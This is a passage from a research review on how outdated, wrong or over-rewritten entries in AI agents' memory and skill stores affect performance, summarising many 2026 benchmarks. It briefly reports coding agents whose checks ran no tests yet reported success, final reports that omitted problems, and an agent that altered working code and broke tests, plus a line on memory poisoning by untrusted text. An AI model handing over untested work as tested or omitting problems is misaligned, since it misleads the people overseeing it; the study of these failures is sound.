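*When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) describes cases in which a small change in how tasks looked made a store harmful. In one, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash built a store while working on clean spreadsheet tasks. When the researchers added noise to the test tasks, an agent without a store did about as well as before. The agent with the store lost 11 tasks and gained 1 under one kind of noise, and lost 10 and gained 1 under another. Splits this uneven would be rare if noise were as likely to help as to hurt.

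In another case, the agent with a store solved 14 of 50 tasks in their clean version and 9 in their noisy version. The agent without a store solved 16 of the noisy tasks, including all 6 that the first agent had solved only when they were clean. The paper attributes the drop to learned skills, which contain assumptions about the surface of the environment that conflict with the noisy version. Those 6 tasks fit this explanation well, because the second agent's success shows that the noise had not made them unsolvable.

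However, the store in that second case may have been of little use to begin with. The agent that used it solved fewer clean tasks than the other agent solved noisy ones. The paper also chose both cases to illustrate the problem, so they are probably among the clearer examples.

*VISE* (2026) found that skills from the original tasks often remained useful when agents applied them, without revision, to changed versions of those tasks. It changed tasks from a benchmark called SkillsBench in three ways. Some variants had different file paths, field names or file formats. Some had different data, such as new records or different access rules. In the rest, requirements that depend on one another changed, so an agent had to keep several parts of its output consistent in a new way.

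Two of the skill-writing methods, SkillEvolver and Co-EvoSkills, scored lower on all three kinds of variant than on the original tasks. A third, SPARK, scored higher on all three, so the variants can't have been harder for every agent. Four other methods lost most when the linked requirements changed, but they still scored higher on the variants overall than agents with no skill.

These findings are compatible, because an outdated skill does harm only when it has lost more value than it originally added. A skill that added 20 points can lose half that benefit and still be worth keeping, while one that added nothing does harm as soon as it misleads the agent. The changes also differed. A new file path leaves most of a procedure intact, and an agent that looks for the old file will soon find it missing. When linked requirements change, the agent can complete every step of the old procedure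 and still produce the wrong output.

### Plans that survive a redesign

Some stored knowledge should still apply after a redesign because it contains nothing specific to the design. Ishmam and Marino relied on this when they collected training data for TimeWarp. They couldn't reuse recorded trajectories across versions because the clicks differ, and having people demonstrate every task on all six versions would have taken too long. Instead, they had people refine a plan for each goal while using only one version of the site. The plans listed checkpoints that the agent had to reach and left out anything specific to that version.

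Another agent then carried out the plans on all six versions and succeeded on 757 of 768 training tasks. This is close to testing a store on redesigned sites, with each plan as a stored entry. The success rate overstates how well the plans work alone, because the agent also received the desired outcome of each task, which was usually the answer. But the plans remained usable on designs their writers had not worked with. Training on the resulting trajectories raised the success rates of two small models, Qwen-3 4B from 20.4% to 37.7% and Llama-3.1 8B from 0.7% to 27.0%.

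A plan saves fewer steps than a skill that goes straight to the right button, because the agent has to find each control itself. But a skill's extra detail can make it fail, as it did with the Magento filter. Filtering the orders by status was still the right thing to do, and the filter was still on the page. The agent failed because its skill also specified what kind of control the filter was.

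## Why agents follow entries that are out of date

A stale entry matches a task as well as it did when it was correct, so retrieval keeps returning it. The model then has to choose between the entry and its other evidence, often with no sign of which is newer. In several experiments, models chose the old information even though they also had the new. The harm depends largely on whether the agent can test the entry against its environment and whether a wrong entry causes an error that the agent notices.

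### Relevance does not show what is current

A store may hold both an outdated statement that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and a newer one that he rides for TotalEnergies. A question about his current team names Sagan but neither team, so it matches both statements about equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested retrieval on 468 Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. A standard similarity search ranked an outdated statement first for 53.0% of the questions and the current one first for 46.4%, roughly what picking a version at random would give.

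The search nearly always returned both versions in its top five results, so a model reading all five could still have found the right answer. To test this, Murshed compared a store that kept every version of each fact with one that kept only the newest. For each question, both stores ranked the same statement first, almost always the current one. Two models then answered from the top five results, with or without the year of each statement.

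| Store | Qwen2.5-14B, no years | Qwen2.5-14B, with years | GLM-4.6, no years | GLM-4.6, with years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every version | 32.7% | 98.3% | 68.4% | 95.7% |
| Newest version only | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.2% |

When the statements had no years, the old versions lowered one model's accuracy by 66 points and the other's by 30. This is hardly a failing of the models, because nothing in the statements showed which was newer. Qwen2.5-14B also apparently favoured whichever version came later in its input. Moving the newer of the top two results to first place lowered its accuracy from 55.8% to 32.9%, while presenting the same results in reverse order raised it well above 55.8%.

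Showing the years almost removed the problem, but a store does not always supply them. Murshed tested two releases of Mem0, and neither returned a date with its memories.

### An old fact beside a new one

Models can also choose the old fact even when their instructions make clear which one is newer. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) used FactConsolidation, a benchmark that gives the model a history of numbered statements, some of which contradict each other. The prompt told the model to rely only on these statements and to treat higher-numbered ones as newer. For 74 of the 100 questions, the history also contained an older, conflicting version of the fact.

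With a history of 455 statements, Qwen2.5-7B answered 45% of the questions correctly when retrieval returned about four statements, and 32% when it returned about 34. The retrieved statements always included the newest version, so retrieval failure can't explain the drop.

The main experiment tested each model on 74 questions, using two sets of four statements for each question. One set contained the newest version of the fact and three unrelated statements. The other set replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version. This swap lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 100% to 44.6%, and Qwen3-14B's from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 cases where a model went from right to wrong, it gave the obsolete answer.

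However, the obsolete statements usually matched the real world, and the newer ones did not. For example, an early statement gave Paris as the capital of France, and a later one gave Harare. The models may therefore have been relying on what they learned in training, though not on that alone, since both accepted every false update when the old version was absent. An old statement that agrees with a model's training could still be much harder for it to disregard than an old address for a settings page.

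Murshed's results help separate the two explanations. Without any statements to read, Qwen2.5-14B answered only 8.8% of those questions correctly and GLM-4.6 24.4%, yet old versions still misled both models when the years were missing. So conflicting entries can mislead a model even when it has no strong prior belief. The loss nearly disappeared when the years were included, which suggests that much of the remaining loss in the numbered histories came from entries conflicting with the models' real-world knowledge. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the two studies used different models and prompts.

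### Whether stronger models do better

Qwen3-14B lost 12 points while Qwen2.5-7B lost 55, which suggests that stronger models are better at using the newer fact, but two models aren't enough to establish this. Qwen3-14B is both larger and from a later generation, so either difference could explain the smaller loss. Both models also come from the same developer and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

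Published scores for GPT-4o on the same task are consistent with this. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) lists a score of 92% for GPT-4o when its input contained the whole shorter history. Qwen2.5-7B scored 37% with the whole history, though perhaps with a different prompt. GPT-4o's score fell to 60% when the history was about forty times longer, so even a capable model can fail to identify the current version of an entry in a large store.

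Larger models are not better in every respect. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) compared models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters within one family and found that one influence on their reliance on stale memory had opposite effects in smaller and larger models. It also cites earlier work in which larger models were sometimes more susceptible to conflicting evidence.

### Changes that nobody states

In FactConsolidation, the old and new statements are about the same thing, so a model can detect the conflict directly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests changes that are only implied. It uses 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. It places both remarks in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens, among conversations about other subjects.

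In the running example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. The first of three kinds of question asks directly whether the old belief still holds, for instance whether the user still commutes by bicycle. The second takes the old belief for granted, for instance by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as for a week's commuting plan, that an assistant can answer well only if it takes the injury into account.

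The scenarios also contain two kinds of change. In one, both remarks concern the same attribute, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other, a change in one attribute affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute.

| Question | Change | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | LightMem | CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Same attribute | 92.0% | 76.0% | 35.0% | 52.5% | 91.0% |
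| Direct | Different attribute | 69.0% | 42.0% | 9.0% | 21.5% | 89.0% |
| Assumes the old belief | Same attribute | 30.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 78.0% |
| Assumes the old belief | Different attribute | 14.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 75.0% |
| Ordinary request | Same attribute | 71.0% | 39.0% | 29.0% | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Ordinary request | Different attribute | 55.0% | 23.0% | 17.0% | 7.5% | 43.0% |
| All | Both | 55.2% | 31.3% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 68.0% |

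The first three systems are language models that read the history directly. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that run on GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% by itself. Chao and colleagues built CUPMem to mark old entries as out of date when new information arrives. CUPMem did far better than the others on questions that assume the old belief, but worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary requests.

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the same-attribute changes when asked directly, but it rejected the old belief only 30% of the time when the question assumed it. An agent may therefore be able to identify a stale entry and still act on it when a task is worded as if the entry were true. People often word tasks this way because they don't always know what has changed.

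Chao and colleagues found that LightMem mishandles implied changes at several stages. When the new remark arrived, LightMem found the old entry among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. When later asked a direct question, it retrieved the new remark 77.5% of the time, but ranked the old entry first in 88.2% of cases and the new one first in 5.2%, because a question about cycling resembles a remark about cycling more than one about a broken leg. Even when it retrieved the new remark, LightMem failed 56.1% of the direct questions and 78.6% of the ordinary requests.

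Some of the scenarios are open to dispute. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later mentions a scorpion in a boot and relentless dry heat. To answer correctly, the assistant has to conclude that the user has left Portland, but a cautious assistant might think the user was only travelling. Experts checked all the scenarios, but part of the gap between the two kinds of change may reflect reasonable doubt.

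Results with other models vary widely. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, adapted the different-attribute scenarios to an agent that rejoins a team after a break. With the best of the existing memory policies they tried, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3%, Qwen3.5-122B 30.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 26.9%. Adding a check for hidden dependencies raised these scores by 18 to 28 points. The check gave no consistent gain on another benchmark, where new information explicitly replaced the old. Both results would be expected if the difficulty with implied changes is working out that an old entry depends on something that has changed.

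### When old entries outweigh the useful ones

A store can hold some stale entries and still be worth having. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, work out when it is not. Let $q$ be the probability that retrieval shows the agent a stale entry, $\eta$ the probability that the agent then follows it, and $\Delta$ the amount by which following it lowers the chance of success. Let $b$ be what the entries that are still correct add to success. Their argument implies that the agent does worse with the store than without one if

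$$q\,\eta\,\Delta > b$$

Suppose retrieval shows a stale entry in half of all tasks, the agent follows it 60% of the time, and following it always causes failure ($\Delta = 1$). The stale entries then lower the success rate by 30 percentage points, so a store whose other entries add only 20 points does more harm than good. If the agent recovers from nine in ten of these mistakes, $\Delta$ falls to 0.1 and the loss to 3 points, and the same store is worth keeping.

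Zhou and colleagues showed in a simulation that keeping outdated entries can be worse than having no memory. An agent had to choose the right tool for each kind of task, and during one phase the right tool changed without notice. In that phase, an agent that kept every old entry active succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory and 95.0% for one that withdrew contradicted entries. The results were almost the same when the agent's tools processed real files.

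An agent whose store replaced an entry only when it recorded a newer success also scored 21.0%. The agent kept choosing the old tool and failing, so it had few new successes to record. A stale entry can therefore persist by keeping the agent from the attempts that would correct it.

These experiments replaced the language model with a fixed program that acted on what it retrieved. They show that a store can become worse than having no store, but they can't show how often a real model would follow a stale entry or recover after doing so.

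### Agents that can check

Agents often recovered from stale instructions in a study of real instruction files. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) found three instructions in active repositories that had been correct until someone moved the code they described. One gave a command for running tests, one the location of a piece of code, and one the steps for adding a component. Across 732 runs, Claude Code, running on either Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5, fixed 22 small bugs with each instruction left stale, corrected or removed. The table shows how many runs used the outdated path.

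| Instruction | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agent receives the whole instruction file, so the stale line was in its input every time. Whether the agent used it depended on the task. Every fix to the first repository ended with running the tests, so the agent needed the test command. No task needed the code location, and no agent went there. When a bug report named the right part of the code, Sonnet still searched the outdated folder from the component instructions in 12 of 20 runs.

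The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the instruction they had. Of the 133 runs that used an outdated path, 130 reached the right place, usually within two more tool calls and mostly by searching the repository. In terms of the condition above, $q$ was 1 and $\eta$ was close to 1 for the test command, but $\Delta$ was close to zero.

The stale entries also caused little extra work. Sonnet made 7.8 tool calls per run with the stale test command, compared with 5.8 with the corrected one. This was the only case in which Mehtiyev and colleagues could detect extra work, and the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. Sonnet made just as many calls with no command at all, because it had to work out how to run the tests itself.

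The agents sometimes missed the failure at first. The test folder no longer existed, so the command ran no tests and ended with an error. But the agents had shortened its output by passing it through a second program, which finished normally, so the system reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the finished fix ran no tests. The fix was nearly always right anyway on these small bugs, but on harder ones an agent could hand over broken code as if it had been tested.

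An agent that can only read cannot find out in this way that an entry is out of date. A model answering from four statements cannot look up the capital of France, and an assistant planning a commute can find out about the user's leg only by asking. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested models on conflicting memories with no way to tell which was right, and found that their main weakness was in seeking clarification. The contrast with agents that can check fits Soatto's finding that the harm from outdated skills depends on how well the agent can compensate by observing its environment. But none of these studies gave the same stale entries to one agent that could check and another that could not. Some of the difference is probably due to the models, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 is much stronger than Qwen2.5-7B.

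### Stale entries that cause no error

Being able to check helps an agent less when the outdated instruction still works. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify Python's `print` command for progress messages, while every module used a logging system instead. Both methods run without an error, so nothing forces the agent to reconsider.

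Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project. They followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code noticed and mentioned the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of its 80 runs. Codex changed working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those runs the changes broke the project's existing tests.

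Xu and Wu attribute this to the model receiving the instruction file as an instruction but the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output, so that text hidden in a web page or file can't take control of the agent. The model therefore ranks an outdated description of the code above the code itself.

To test this explanation, they added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, saying that existing code takes precedence where it disagrees with the documentation. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, which shows that they could recognise and use its conventions. The result is weaker evidence for the explanation, because an agent would probably obey such a sentence whatever had caused its earlier choices.

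The agents were also not clearly wrong to follow the file. Xu and Wu had decided that the file was the outdated source, but the agents had no way to know that. A team that had just decided to replace logging with `print` would leave the same evidence and want its agents to follow the file.

### The same entry in the next session

An agent that works around a stale entry usually leaves it in place for the next agent. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' study, the final report mentioned the problem in only 21 of the 133 runs that used an outdated path. None of those reports proposed correcting the instruction, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The agents had been asked only to fix a bug, so these results show only what they do by default.

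The stage at which Sonnet ran into the mistake also affected whether it told the user. When the bug report named the faulty function, Sonnet usually ran into the missing test folder while checking its fix, and it mentioned the problem in 17 of 20 runs. When the bug report was vague, Sonnet ran into the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and mentioned it in none of 20 runs. A maintainer who reads only Sonnet's final report would often see a working fix and have no reason to open the instruction file.

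## Entries that are wrong when written or made worse by rewriting

Stored context can mislead an agent even when the environment has not changed, because some entries are wrong when written and others lose important information when a model rewrites them. Agents tend to imitate the examples they retrieve and then store the results, so these errors can multiply.

### How wrong entries get into a store

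An agent that learns from its own attempts has to determine which ones succeeded, often by using a language model that isn't given the right answer. If that model judges a failed attempt successful, the agent stores the mistake as an example to follow. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) suggests that weaker models also write noisier workflows, skills and lessons, which agents then have trouble ignoring.

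On four of WebArena's sites, agents with no store and 15 steps per task did better than agents with ReasoningBank and 10 steps, by about 8 points with GPT-5.4-mini and about 5 points with two stronger models. The extra steps explain part of these gaps. When both had 10 steps, Gemini 3 Flash solved 39.3% of tasks with ReasoningBank and 41.4% with no store. Noisy entries may explain some of the remaining difference.

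A model can also draw too broad a lesson from a real success. Suppose an agent places an order without entering an address because the shop already has one on file. A skill based on that attempt will leave out the address and fail for a new customer. *When Not to Imitate* (2026) argues that skills taken only from successes tend to become templates that agents apply unconditionally. It instead stores each skill with the conditions for using it, warning signs, actions to avoid and ways to recover. On AppWorld, this raised success by up to 23.8% over methods that learn only from successes. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) similarly asks the model to list the decisions that mattered in an attempt, cite evidence from the trajectory, and state when each insight applies and when it does not.

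Summaries can drop the evidence or conditions a conclusion depends on. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), models kept a running ledger and compressed their memory after each step. The researchers planted one wrong subtotal at the start. When the compressed memory left out the original figures, the error spoiled about 7 of the 8 later steps for both an 8-billion-parameter model and Claude Sonnet, and a correction at the end recovered very little. Without the planted error, no step went wrong, so repeated compression didn't create errors in this test, but it removed the figures the model needed to correct one.

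Outsiders can also introduce errors. An agent that automatically saves untrusted text may carry a harmful instruction from one session into later ones (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026, *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*).

### How errors compound

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that the more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. They call this *experience-following*. It helps when the stored output is correct, but when that output is wrong, the agent is likely to copy the mistake and store the copy, so it can retrieve two bad examples in later tasks.

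They tested one agent that answered questions about hospital records, one that predicted a car's path and one that identified network attacks. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, which is far weaker than current models. The table shows success rates under four rules for adding to the store.

| What the agent adds to its starting examples | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
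| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored every attempt than when they stored nothing new, and the third did almost the same either way. All three did best when attempts were checked against the known answer, but an agent doing real work has no known answers to check against.

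The hospital results also show that a store can contain many errors and still help. The language model approved about 1,780 attempts there, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of the approved attempts must have been wrong. The agent still did almost twice as well as with its starting examples alone, possibly because the correct entries were more similar to the new questions than the starting examples were.

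To check whether errors were compounding, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored output with the correct one. When the agent stored every attempt, or every attempt the language model approved, it fell increasingly behind the corrected version. When it stored only attempts close to the known answer, it started behind but eventually caught up.

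Deleting entries can also lower success when the judgments behind the deletions are poor. On network attacks, removing entries with a bad record raised success from 63.3% to 67.7% when the record was based on known answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when the record was based on a language model's judgments.

Deleting a wrong lesson may not be enough. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that the trajectories the lesson influenced stay in the store. A model that later summarises those trajectories can write the same lesson again. To avoid reusing stored lessons directly, their system keeps only trajectories and outcomes. It writes guidance for a task when the trajectories seem to warrant it, and discards the guidance afterwards.

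Newer models were tested on held-out tasks from ALFWorld, an online shop and simulated science experiments. The table gives each model's average over the three.

| Model | No store | Trajectories | Lessons | Both | Trajectories, with temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 24.0% | 35.6% | 33.0% | 25.3% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 44.5% | 59.6% | 52.3% | 55.1% | 67.5% |
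| Gemma-4-31B | 53.4% | 65.2% | 61.6% | 67.6% | 68.2% |

Adding stored lessons to trajectories lowered success for two of the three models, which fits the idea that lessons can preserve mistakes. But on average every kind of store did better than having no store, so the paper's title overstates the problem. The direct evidence that errors recur is only a correlation between earlier and later lessons. Temporary guidance may have worked best partly because the system also learned when to write it and what kind to write.

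### Skills that models write for themselves

A model can also use what it already knows to write a skill before it attempts the task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared such skills with ones written by experts. The current version of the benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields. Across 18 combinations of model and agent program, expert skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The researchers also tested model-written skills in three of those combinations.

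| Agent | No skills | Skills written by the model | Skills written by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

None of three 2026 papers found an average gain from self-written skills, but the size of the loss is uncertain. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark, and *Skill∞* (2026) found a loss of 2.6 points in its own tests. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that some tasks and instructions changed between versions, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

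Li and colleagues examined attempts where the kind of skill had made an unusually large difference. In 10 of 12 attempts with Codex or Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills written for it. That explains why the skills did not help, but it doesn't explain a loss of 11 points, because an agent that ignores its skills should do about as well as one with none. In one Claude Code attempt, writing the skill used up the time for the task itself.

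Some of the skills also stated errors as fact. One task was to calculate the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The model's skill said the coordinates were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. In two attempts, the agent ran the script without questioning it and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The expert's skill had warned against assuming millimetres. Ten days later, however, the benchmark's maintainers changed the scoring to also accept answers based on millimetres, so the assumption was more reasonable than it first appeared.

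This comparison is weak evidence about stores that agents build up over many tasks. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the model writes its skill after seeing the task, and an agent uses it immediately. Models can also produce much better skills with more elaborate methods. In *Skill∞*, automatically optimised skills reached 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for expert skills.

### What rewriting removes

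A skill written by an expert can get worse if a model repeatedly rewrites it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, had six models rewrite expert skills thirty times. In each round, the model received the current text and a one-sentence topic, and had to find problems and fix them. It received no tasks and no information about how well the skill worked. Agents running on the same models then used the rewritten skills.

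On SkillsBench, average success fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite of the skills and by 14.6 points after thirty, from 40.2% to 25.7%. Every agent's success rate was lower after thirty rewrites than before. On a set of logic questions, thirty rewrites lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 71.4%, about the same as with no skill. On medical calculations, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% that models achieved with no skill.

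Guo and colleagues suggest that rewriting pulls a skill towards what the model would have written anyway. To test this, they had each model write ten skills from the topic alone. They then split the expert's skill into items, such as a paragraph, a list entry or a block of code, and counted how many of the ten contained each item's content. After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the items found in all ten remained, compared with 23.1% of those found in none.

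The missing items accounted for much of the loss. Restoring the lost items that the model had never written itself recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points on SkillsBench, while restoring the other lost items recovered 4.4. Guo and colleagues also deleted text from the original skills, using two of the models. Removing items that a model would not have written lowered success by 4.6 points, while removing the same number of words from the other items raised it by 0.6.

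Having a different model do the rewriting is unlikely to solve the problem. When an item was missing from all ten of one model's skills, it was also missing from all ten of another model's skills 82% of the time, compared with 48% if the omissions were unrelated. When GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol used each other's rewritten skills, both still did worse than with the originals.

Most rewrites are not useful even when models get feedback, although feedback can identify the few that are. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026), models revised skills after seeing the results of earlier attempts, and only 55 of 388 revisions set a new best score in validation. All the revisions that the researchers finally selected came from conditions in which the model had seen failed attempts.

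### Keeping what the model does not know

As a remedy, Guo and colleagues propose SkillDiff, which keeps the expert's text unchanged but puts a tag in front of each item that appears in none of the model's ten skills. It also adds a short note at the top with an instruction for the agent to carry the tagged steps into its plan as written, without simplifying them into a more generic approach.

SkillDiff raised success on SkillsBench by an average of 4.8 points, with gains ranging from 1.1 points for Qwen3.8-Flash to 12.6 for GPT-5.6-Luna. GPT-5.6-Luna's scores varied by about 4 points between repeated runs with the same skill, so several of the smaller gains could be due to chance. But all six agents improved, which makes a real benefit likely. Guo and colleagues compared tagged skills only with untagged ones, so some of the gain may come from asking the agent to follow the skill closely,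 regardless of which items are tagged.

These results matter most for an agent in a new environment, where a store is useful because it supplies information the model lacks. A model can write sensible general advice about online shops without information about a particular one, but it can't infer that shop's refund rules. In SkillsBench, expert skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that models already learn more of the procedures in the last two fields during training.

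Guo and colleagues ran the test closest to this situation, in which agents had to follow the written customer-service policy of one airline or one shop. After the policies were rewritten thirty times, the success rate fell from 64.0% to 25.6% with GPT-5.6-Luna and from 72.6% to 18.9% with GPT-6.1-Sol. Restoring the lost rules that the models would not have written themselves raised success to 48.2% and 37.8% respectively. Restoring the other lost rules did not help GPT-5.6-Luna and barely helped GPT-6.1-Sol.

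However, protecting every unusual entry would be unsafe in a store that an agent writes itself. Guo and colleagues started with expert skills, in which an unusual item is probably there for a good reason. In an agent's own store, an unusual entry may record a real quirk of the environment or may be a mistake. Requiring support from several episodes, as MemCo does, would filter out some mistakes, but it would also delay accepting a correct fact that the agent has seen only once. If the agent can safely test the entry in its environment, it doesn't have to wait for more episodes.

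## Detecting and repairing outdated entries

Repairing an outdated entry can restore much of its value, but the outdated part has to be found first. That is hard even with a complete record of what changed. When six agents had to update skills after new software releases, the best scored 69.7% and the worst 29.9%. Other methods find outdated entries by running checks or waiting for failures. One method instead leaves the stored entries unchanged and checks each action against the current page.

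### Broken web tests

Software testers faced a similar problem before LLM agents existed. To test a website, they record a script that clicks through it, finding each button by a locator such as the button's identifier or its place in the page's code. If a developer renames the identifier, the script fails even though the button still works. Chen and colleagues note that recorded scripts break mostly because locators change and pages are reorganised, and less often because a function has been removed.

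Testers can choose locators that are likely to keep working after a redesign, or use "self-healing" scripts, which use the page's structure or appearance to search for the intended target when the old locator fails. The Magento status filter from SkillShift-Bench broke in much the same way. A self-healing script might have found the new filter, but it would also have needed a new action, because the filter was no longer a menu.

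An agent may also use a working stored skill in the wrong situation, because it decides when to use each one. Recorded tests do not have this problem because a test script runs at a fixed point.

### Updating skills after a software release

*Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can keep skills up to date when they know exactly what changed. It used 105 releases from 57 public code repositories, most of them for AI software. For the version before each release, two models each wrote a set of skills for using the software, and an expert picked the better set and corrected it. An agent then received these skills and the official patch, which lists every change to the code, and had 50 turns to update the skills.

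The researchers marked every line of the old skills that the patch showed to be obsolete. Each set of skills had between 5 and 375 such lines, with a median of 92. Every set had some because the researchers selected releases that made skills outdated, so the benchmark doesn't show how often releases do this in general.

Let $G$ be the set of obsolete lines and $R$ the set of old lines that the agent deleted or changed. The agent's scores are

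$$\text{Recall} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|G \cap R|}{|G| + |R|}$$

Recall is the share of obsolete lines that the agent dealt with, and precision is the share of its changes that were to obsolete lines. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are. Suppose a set of skills has 100 lines, of which 10 are obsolete:

| What the agent changes | Recall | Precision | F1 |
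|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lines, both obsolete | 20% | 100% | 33% |
| 12 lines, 8 of them obsolete | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| All 100 lines | 100% | 10% | 18% |

The next table gives the real results, averaged over three attempts at each release. Its last two columns cover 20 of the hardest releases, which the agents tried again after the researchers told them which skill files contained obsolete lines.

| Model | Precision | F1 | Affected files found | F1, hard releases | F1, hard releases, told which files |
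|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.7% | 69.7% | 95% | 53.6% | 62.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 72.4% | 64.3% | 95% | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7% | 58.8% | 93% | 48.2% | 54.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.6% | 47.0% | 74% | 19.0% | 36.6% |
| Doubao Seed 2 Pro | 73.3% | 39.8% | 53% | 16.9% | 37.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.9% | 29.9% | 51% | 10.1% | 23.0% |

The three lowest-scoring models changed too little. MiniMax-M2.5 was usually right about the lines it changed, but it changed only 22.6% of the obsolete lines and never opened many of the affected files. It also ran out of turns in 68.6% of its attempts, so a higher turn limit might have helped.

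GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake of changing many lines that the patch had not made obsolete, though it also dealt with 74.6% of the obsolete lines, more than any other model. Some of the extra edits were harmless rewording, but such edits can delete correct guidance. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the quality of the finished skills, both ranked GPT-5.4's second, ahead of GLM-5.1's, so the F1 score may overstate the damage from its extra edits.

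Knowing which files to edit raised the average F1 on the hard releases from 32.8% to 45.0%, and the three weakest models gained the most. Even then, no model exceeded 62.3%. An agent that has opened the right file still has to work out which lines a code change affects, and may have to follow that change through examples, tables and scripts.

This experiment also suggests that better records could help. If each skill listed the source files it was based on, a program could compare that list with the patch and point the agent to the skills most likely to need updating. Duan and colleagues recommend recording at least the release each skill came from. A version number would show that a skill might be out of date, but not which lines were wrong.

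Any change to an obsolete line counts as a success in these scores, even if the new line is also wrong. The researchers also did not test whether agents work better with the updated skills. The six models are weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which may do better.

In a smaller test, the researchers asked whether such skills are worth maintaining. GPT-5.4 did one task for each of ten repositories, and people scored the results out of 10. It averaged 5.9 with neither the skills nor the source code, 8.7 with the skills, 8.6 with the source code and 9.0 with both. It used about 52,000 tokens per task with the skills alone and 273,000 with the source code alone. Accurate skills therefore mainly saved the agent from reading the code. If an agent can read the code and nobody can update a skill reliably, deleting the skill may increase token use without lowering the quality of the work much.

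### Replaying checks from earlier successes

Websites seldom publish a description of what has changed. The method Soatto calls selective maintenance doesn't need one, because it uses checks from occasions when the skill worked. The system replays these checks in the current environment without calling a language model. If the environment looks different, the system determines whether the difference conflicts with the skill, repairs any conflicting parts and tests the result. If a local repair is not enough, it rebuilds the skill.

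A hypothetical skill that filters GitLab issues by label might check that the Filter button opens a list containing "Label", and that choosing "bug" leaves only issues with that label. Both checks would still pass after a change of colour scheme, so the skill would stay as it is. If the site renamed "Label" to "Tag", the first check would fail and the system would have to repair only that step.

This repair produced the gain of up to 67 points over outdated skills and cut the number of steps by up to 37%. The method takes few resources to run, so a system could replay the checks every time it loads a skill.

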